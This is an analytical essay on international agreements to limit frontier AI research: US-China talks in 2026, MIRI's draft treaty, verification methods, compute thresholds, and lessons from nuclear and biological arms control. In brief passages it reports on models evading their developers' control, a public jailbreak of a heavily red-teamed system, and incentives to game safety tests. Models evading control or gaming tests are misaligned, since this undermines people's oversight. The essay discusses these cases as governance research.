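Any agreement to limit frontier research would need the United States and China. The two governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, without lasting results. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China's commerce ministry told reporters that the first of the new talks took place that September as part of a round of trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026).

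Later that month President Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), which draws on a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both report these agreements and a further meeting by or in November. The White House announced that both sides had also agreed to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's item used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

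On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of the US and China exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing what American officials expected from the talks, not a commitment by either country.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"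 for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and Bessent described only the military understanding.

Competition continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the public record, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and have an unexplained understanding about weapons, but they have not agreed to limit any research.

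### Epistemic communities and the ozone layer

Scientists' statements can affect what states agree to, even though they bind nobody. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described how this happens through an "epistemic community". This is a network of recognised experts, often from several countries, who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. When ministers face an unfamiliar technical problem, they turn to experts. If the experts advising different governments belong to the same community, those governments hear similar advice and may come to see their interests similarly. The influence lasts if members of the community get jobs in ministries and international bodies.

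One of Haas's main cases was the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Over the next decade, people who accepted their theory gained influential positions in American agencies and the UN Environment Programme and pressed for international controls. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFCs by half in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. They later agreed to phase out CFCs entirely.

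Economic factors also helped the scientists a good deal. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the United States backed the protocol largely because official estimates showed benefits to Americans far above the costs. If so, the scientists mattered less than Haas thought, although the estimates relied on their theory.

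AI meets some of these conditions. Governments are plainly uncertain, they have asked scientists for help, and a few companies in a few countries do most of the frontier work. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua all had roles in the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus and the Beijing red lines. But such experts have uneven access to governments. China and Britain have brought them into official advisory work, while the US government is not among the nominating countries named in the safety report or on the Singapore list.

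Agreement about causes is weaker. Chemists could test Molina and Rowland's mechanism in a laboratory and look for its products in the stratosphere. AI researchers can show that a safeguard fails, but they disagree about whether more capable systems are likely to escape human control, and no measurement has yet settled the question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, all contributed to the same safety report as Bengio, who fears catastrophe. It seems experts can agree on a summary of the evidence and still draw quite different conclusions from it.

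The economic conditions are even worse, because a chemical company could replace CFCs with another coolant, but a company that gave up frontier AI research would have no equivalent product to sell. Many of the leading experts also work for the companies that an agreement would restrain, which gives them unusual knowledge of the danger and a strong financial interest in continuing the research. So an epistemic community on AI safety probably exists, but it includes fewer people than sign joint statements, and it has less to offer the companies whose cooperation it needs.

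### What foreign policy experts expect

The ozone hole was a visible shock that reinforced the scientists' warnings. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts what might have a similar effect on AI. They ran the survey for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. The experts also gave a forecast for 2035 on a scale of 0 to 100. The ends of the scale were full coherence, in which all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, and full fragmentation, in which each runs its own competing framework.

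The experts expected little coherence. Their mean score was 32 and the median 29, and more than 80% answered below 50. They were much more divided about capabilities. 46% expected frontier AI to remain concentrated among two or three actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens.

| Event | Expected effect on AI governance |
|---|---|
| Binding international treaty | More than 70% expected more coherence |
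| Serious AI accident | More than 70% expected more coherence, 9% minimal effect |
| Protests against AI | 44% expected more coherence, 35% minimal effect |
| Conflict between the US and China | 53% expected more fragmentation |

The result for treaties is close to true by definition, since the scale defines coherence as common rules with enforcement. The result for accidents is more informative, but the experts judged an accident's effects, not its likelihood. An accident could also come too late, or frighten governments into secrecy. Brandt and Segal found that a plurality thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement, so the modest talks of 2026 matter more than their content suggests.

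The experts were mostly members of CFR or of foreign policy institutes linked to it. About 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Only 39% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with AI's technical development, compared with 73% for international relations. The survey is therefore a poor guide to opinion in Beijing, though a reasonable one to what the American foreign policy establishment expects.

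### What nobody has agreed to do

No government has accepted an international duty to stop, slow or disclose frontier research. No inspector has the right to enter an AI laboratory in another country, and states have not agreed on a threshold above which a training run needs permission. If researchers discover an unforeseen danger, no international body can decide how to respond.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing depends on several people's private judgements. Someone in a laboratory has to notice a problem and think it serious. The company's managers have to agree, then tell their own government, and that government has to decide to tell its rival. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have. About 41% of serious incidents would then reach the other side. If researchers recognised only half of serious incidents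 and the other steps stayed the same, the figure would fall to about 26%, however well the channel was designed.

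## How a treaty limiting AI research could be written and checked

Governments have not negotiated a treaty to limit AI research, but researchers outside government have drafted some. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Two of its leaders argued in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen treaty articles and a commentary on each. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to halt the advance of general AI well before it reaches that point,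 because nobody knows how much more progress that would take, and before AGI can automate AI research.

### Members and limits on computing

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other states later. Both would have to approve any new policy, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that did the daily work. Taiwan poses a difficulty because its company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing. It already accepts inspections of its nuclear sites this way, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

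Other countries would join mainly to keep their access to AI chips, which members would not normally sell to outsiders. Members would accept limits on the number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
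| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Complete ban |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, partly because nobody can recall the ones with open weights.

Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit needs about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so hobbyists could train small models on their own machines, but a forbidden training run would be impractically slow. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they couldn't tell what a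 monitored machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power use. Smaller ones are harder to find, and the paper concedes that locating every cluster above the limit would be a challenge.

### Why a cap on computing would not last

Earlier proposals relied more heavily on computing limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) made such a cap its main provision. Scher and colleagues also want a cap, but they expect better methods to make it ineffective, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold every year.

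Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the compute needed to train its equal falls about threefold each year. After a little over four years, somebody could train its equal with 10²⁴ FLOP. After about eight and a half, 10²² would be enough, and training runs of that size need no permission. The clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate, so a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two chips after two years and below one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the proposal describes as undesirable even if possible.

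A single discovery might come without the warning that gradual progress would give. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Methods outside deep learning might need very few chips.

The threefold estimate comes from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so progress under a cap might well be slower. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that several of the most important improvements have different benefits in small and large training runs, so researchers without large computers could struggle to tell which ideas were worth having. But it also cites a study of innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed fewer than eight H100s to develop.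 A cap on computing would leave that work legal. A cap alone might be enough for a pause of a year or two, but Scher and colleagues expect to need decades, and over that period their case for restricting research as well is strong.

### What researchers could no longer do

The draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training AI across many scattered sites, improvements in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. An international Research Controls division would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody in a member state could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

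That condition could be hard to apply, because someone improving a medical model might find a technique that improves every model. The draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries. Like the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, it depends on the researcher's own judgement of the danger, but here the researcher would also have to give up the credit for a discovery.

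### Enforcement

If a member suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the request unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' intelligence agencies to watch each other anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

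Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never signed. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The authors think spelling out the threat would make it a better deterrent, and they cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The precedent is of little help if the violator is the United States or China, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The agreement between them would therefore last only while both preferred it to a race.

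A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It is hard to see who would make a departing superpower give up its chips.

### What makes research easier or harder to check

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips, but Scher identifies several features of AI research that would help them. One is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs a lot of computing power, which is easier to detect.

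The small number of skilled people also helps. Scher and colleagues used the author lists of technical reports to estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff between them. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Governments could realistically keep in touch with groups of that size. It would be much harder with the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, and impossible with the millions who know the basics.

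Criminal penalties would discourage most researchers and nearly all investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Automation makes checking harder because a secret project with capable AI agents needs fewer people, so fewer might reveal it. Governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than people without violating anyone's privacy, but only if they knew where the systems were running. The 2025 draft concentrates on training, on the reasoning that existing models couldn't yet contribute much to building superintelligence. It warns that once models can automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would have to control their use as well. OpenAI's agents already do enough research that a treaty drafted today would probably need those controls from the start.

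### Methods of checking

Scher lists 28 measures, some of which prevent violations instead of detecting them. For laboratories that declare themselves, the most promising measures are automated. Software could scan an organisation's code and experiment records and report only possible violations, without revealing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Both sides would have to trust this AI, and inspectors would need proof that it had been given all the code and records. Governments could also station inspectors in laboratories, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance, which would mainly prevent accidental violations.

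Inspectors could check that training on monitored computers used only known methods, so that nobody could apply forbidden discoveries on the largest machines. They could also test new models for improvements that the permitted computing and methods didn't explain. Finding one would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because nobody can yet predict a model's abilities accurately.

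Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher expects intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to be most effective at finding hidden projects, supplemented by interviews with researchers and officials. The 2025 draft would offer whistleblowers anonymity and asylum, and cancel any contract that forbids them to report.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on both how many people work on it and how dangerous they think it is. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 87%. If AI agents replace all but 20 of them, the chance falls to 18%. If those 20 come to see the work as much more dangerous, and each now has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so rises to 64%.

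Whistleblowing would probably work less well than calculated, because real colleagues are not independent. The leaders of a secret project would choose people who thought the danger was small or the cause was worth it, and those people would reinforce each other's views. Whistleblowing would probably work worst in a country that punishes whistleblowers' relatives.

### The aim of an agreement and its ending

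Scher and colleagues would not set an end date for the restrictions. Their possible conditions for lifting them include years of success in solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how comparable treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None has a clause that defines success and ends the treaty once it is achieved. Their provisions for ending mostly cover states that want to leave early. An AI agreement is different because most supporters want to resume development eventually. Finke therefore distinguishes termination from relaxation, in which members raise the computing limit step by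 step.

The right condition for ending the treaty depends on the treaty's aim. The table's last two columns give Finke's ratings of how well each condition would track the real danger and how easily members could tell that they had met it.

| Aim | Ending it suggests | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy time to decide what to do | A fixed date | Low | High |
| Make advanced AI safe to build | Agreed progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium |
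| End the race between developers | A single global AI project | Medium | High |
| Never build superintelligence | None | Medium | High |

Governments with different aims could sign the same treaty and later disagree about when to lift its limits. If engineers solved alignment, a government worried only about losing control of AI would no longer want the limits, but one worried about unemployment might want to keep them.

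A precise safety test doesn't necessarily solve this. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did it within five days. If a treaty had depended on the first result, its members would have relaxed the limits too soon. Companies that wanted to resume work would also have a strong incentive to focus on passing the test instead of on the safety it was supposed to measure.

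Finke recommends an agreement lasting five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This avoids settling the science in advance, but a government that expected to win a race could refuse to agree and wait.

Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. He worries that an outsider might catch up while the members were still bound. Scher and colleagues, who want twelve months' notice, worry more about the departing member.

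### How long a pause can last

A pause can become harder to police even if every member complies. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this "Plan A", they would pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart five years later.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause of this kind. The follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its progress initially comes from copying. If it cheats from the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But because both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, a follower that starts cheating two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months to catch up, which leaves the other side much less time to detect the cheating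 and respond.

The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring the countries need. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries verifiably do safety research during the pause, the pause can last until month 25.

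Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for real countries, but the mechanism is plausible and a problem for a five-year pause. It also supports a less prominent part of the MIRI draft, which would let the Executive Council limit chip production and would restrict research into better chips. Both measures would slow the growth in computing power that makes cheating faster.

### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

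*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The similarities they usually cite are the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of peaceful and military uses, and rivalry between great powers. They also recognise large differences: private companies lead AI development, software is easy to copy, and nothing has yet united governments as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

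Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But they emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling them doesn't recall model weights that a developer has already released. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on hardware. That is encouraging for the chip provisions of the MIRI draft. It is little evidence that the research provisions could be checked, because nuclear inspectors mainly account for materials and equipment and have never had to confirm that physicists were not pursuing a line of theory.

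In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The MIRI draft avoids the Baruch Plan's most obvious flaw by giving the United States and China equal vetoes. But it would require both to stop their own programmes, which the NPT did not require of the superpowers.

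The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer comparison, because it concerns laboratory work that can be hard to tell apart from legitimate science. It has 189 parties but no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect its biotechnology companies' secrets.

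The Soviet programme is also a warning about relying on whistleblowers. Reports from just 1% of its staff each year would have numbered in the hundreds. Fear explains much of the silence, but so does belief in a secret American programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he had been convinced there was one. AI researchers who are sure that a rival is cheating might keep quiet for the same reason, even if they think their own work is very dangerous. Still, defectors revealed a good deal that satellites could not.

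### Objections to the MIRI draft

The most obvious drawback is the loss of useful AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits, but reply that people could still use existing models and developers could still build systems for medicine or self-driving cars. This only partly answers the objection, since some of the benefit would come from better general-purpose models, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Their underlying argument is that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably conclude that the agreement would do more harm than good.

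Checking research means watching scientists, and inspectors might interview them, follow their careers and monitor their work computers. In defence of such measures, Scher and colleagues argue that governments already keep nuclear research secret and that the home country could supervise interviews. Scher is more worried in the later paper, and warns that without safeguards governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring could also make researchers less willing to report what they knew, if they felt that the authorities treated them as suspects, and voluntary reports are among the best evidence inspectors could get.

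The treaty's drafters answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that, without an agreement, a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. If that is likely within a few years, having two governments watch data centres is the smaller danger. But if it is remote, the agreement would create a new concentration of power to prevent a speculative one. The Executive Council could also amend the treaty on its own, so Washington and Beijing could change the other members' obligations without their consent. The drafters could fix this fairly easily by giving the other members a vote on amendments, though this would slow amendments down.

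Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and President Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI supports that assessment. But they also describe a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They recommend hotlines on AI between Washington and Beijing, and the incident channel that the two governments announced in September is a step in that direction.

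### Joint laboratories and milder alternatives

Governments could move frontier research into one institution instead of halting it. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), staffed by scientists from all member countries. It would be the only place in the world allowed to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies doing less advanced but still risky work would bear the burden of proving in advance that it was safe. The idea is often compared to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but CERN has no monopoly on particle physics.

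A single laboratory would have no competitors, so it could stop for a year without falling behind. It would also concentrate enormous power. Finke points out that it could become powerful compared with any one member state, and that creating it might take more cooperation than governments have ever achieved. The Baruch Plan, which made a similar proposal, failed. The laboratory's staff would matter even more than researchers do today, because no rival laboratory would be in a position to notice if they became complacent.

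Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A spreads power across more companies and countries. Each government would regulate its own companies and let the others check. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. If the deal collapsed, each side could disable the computing capacity the other had added since signing. Countries might make this easier by putting new data centres on neutral territory, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

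The plan's openness about research also offers a milder alternative to a ban. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness could let people learn which work was frightening and stop doing it. It would help outsiders judge the danger for themselves, but it would also help the trailing country catch up. In Gan's model, closely matched countries have less time to respond to a secret advance, so a more open agreement might need faster and more expensive monitoring.

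Shared safety standards would require the least from governments. Countries already agree on standards for civil aviation through a UN agency and enforce them at home. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national regulation with an international inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty and an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Governments could begin with tests that companies already run, but common standards would not stop anyone from building more capable systems that met them.

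MIRI's researchers don't recommend starting with steps that let frontier research continue. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on their book's website, they argue that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They are still working on smaller proposals in case governments prefer them.

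## Why no policy can cover every dangerous case

Treaty drafts and laws on AI research have to describe dangerous work in advance, for example as any training run above a certain number of calculations. Every description misses some dangerous work and includes some harmless work, for four reasons. General terms have borderline cases. Nobody can foresee everything that research will turn up. People tend to learn what a technology does only once it is hard to change. And regulators can't measure danger directly, so they have to measure a proxy. Better drafting helps with some of these problems but does almost nothing for others.

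### Doubtful cases in ordinary words

If a town council bans vehicles from a park, the ban clearly applies to a lorry, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle or a child's electric car. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, used an example like this in 1958, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called the problem "open texture". A general term has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, where an official has to choose. Hart did not regard this simply as a defect, because a rule that settled the doubtful cases in advance would do so before anyone had thought about them. The councillors who banned vehicles were thinking about traffic and quiet, and had never compared quiet with a child's fun in a toy car.

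Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, replied that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. If veterans put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it is clearly a vehicle, but it would be silly to remove it under a rule against vehicles in the park. Similarly, a ban on AI agents entering other people's computers without permission would apply to an agent that broke into a hospital's network and repaired a dangerous flaw. Hospitals would disagree about whether to welcome the repair or report the break-in to the police.

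Terms in AI policy are unclear partly because lawmakers and researchers define them differently. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares a 2019 survey of AI researchers with published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on technical function, while the policy documents compared systems with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warn that comparisons with people suit imagined future systems better than software already in use, so rules that rely on them may miss current dangers. Such comparisons would be hard to avoid in a law on AGI.

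Legislators can remove much of the doubt by setting numerical thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This still leaves some questions open, because developers often use one model to write training data for another. SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in later modifications such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but does not mention the computing used to write the data. The preamble to the EU's AI Act expressly counts it. A Californian court could settle the point without much difficulty. Open texture can usually be managed this way, provided that somebody has the authority to decide.

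### Cases nobody foresaw

In 1899 Germany's Imperial Court held that tapping an electricity supply was not theft, because the law of theft protected "things" and electricity was not a thing. Parliament created a new offence the following year. Contracts have the same problem. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract can't list every contingency, it matters who owns the assets, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

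Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu applied this idea to legislation in *Incomplete Law* (2003). A law may describe a harmful outcome broadly without identifying the actions that lead to it, as the law of negligence does. Or it may list forbidden actions but miss some. No list can be complete, because people keep inventing new actions, sometimes to get round it.

Somebody therefore has to keep making law after the legislature has finished, and Pistor and Xu asked who should. Courts mostly act after the harm, when someone brings a case. Regulators can act earlier, but they also stop some harmless activity by mistake. Pistor and Xu favoured regulators where the possible harm is large and the dangerous actions are standard enough for an official to recognise. Frontier AI research meets the first condition but not the second, because researchers are trying to do things that nobody has done before.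 A regulator would therefore have strong reasons to intervene early but would struggle to tell when to do so.

Lack of foresight does not explain every gap in policy, though. The drafters of SB 53 anticipated both cyberattacks by unsupervised models and models that evade their developers' control, less than a year before AI companies reported such incidents. Even so, the law probably did not cover those incidents.

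### Learning too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city could have restricted cars in 1900 without much opposition, but its council could hardly have predicted smog and suburbs. Collingridge advised favoring choices that people can easily correct later.

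That advice is hard to follow when mistakes are permanent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of autonomous models. It rates AI companies' political influence as reversible. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that governments should act early, through measures that cost relatively little now and keep restraint possible.

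The AI Act shows how slowly law can move. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules before the Act became law in 2024, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency and has exceptions. Tests before release reveal some of a technology's effects earlier, and legislators can give early rules an expiry date. Neither measure helps much if the damage happens during the tests.

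### Measuring something other than danger

Lawmakers cannot directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so they use a proxy, most often training compute. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), compute is attractive because regulators can count it, detect it and deny people access to it, and because only a few companies make the chips.

Any stand-in for danger, such as the amount of computation used in training, will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, which came out the following year and beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, so the presumption covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3. Neither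 model is especially dangerous by the standards of late 2026, but the threshold could also cover the weaker of two dangerous models and miss the stronger one.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits what examining the model itself can achieve. No single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

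No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever send a forbidden message. If such a checker existed, we could use it to determine, for any program P, whether P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P in isolation and sends the forbidden message if P finishes, then run the checker on the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

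Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying that a particular AI system is safe. It rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. In 2009 engineers published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. A checker can also avoid passing any bad program if it is allowed to reject programs it cannot decide about. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to computers with finite memory, although checking every possible state of a real one would take impossibly long.

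A regulator could use this freedom to refuse permission unless the developer supplies a proof. It would still be hard to say what the developer should prove. Unlike "sends no data outside this network," "causes no catastrophe" is not a precise property of a system, because it depends on what people and other machines do with the system's output.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

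More efficient training would undermine a legal threshold for the same reason that it would undermine a treaty's cap on computing, and a simple formula shows how soon. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes *C* operations to train today, the threshold is *T*, and the computation needed for that ability falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years the model needs *C*/*f*ᵗ operations. It drops below the threshold when *C*/*f*ᵗ = *T*, which gives

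*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln *f*.

With *C* = 10²⁶, *T* = 10²⁵ and *f* = 3, the answer is about 2.1 years. After that, a developer could build the dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

The main uncertainty is *f*. The most recent estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), pools four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5. But half of the weight is on a fall in the cost of running models, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. Older figures are more relevant to a threshold on training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6.

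MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the range. For each level of capability, it tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model had used to reach that level so far, then averages the rates of decline using subjective weights. Those weights make the exact figure doubtful, but catch-up progress is the right thing to measure here, because a dangerous model below the threshold is just as dangerous if its developer copied most of the ideas.

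| Estimate | *f* per year | Time for a model at 10²⁶ to fall below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli (mostly the cost of running models) | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Illustration above | 3 | 2.1 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 1 year (3.3 years to 7 months) |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

The formula assumes that *f* is the same for large and small training runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at the frontier, people working below a threshold benefit less, and the threshold lasts longer than the table suggests.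 But Epoch AI also thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data, which small developers can often buy or copy.

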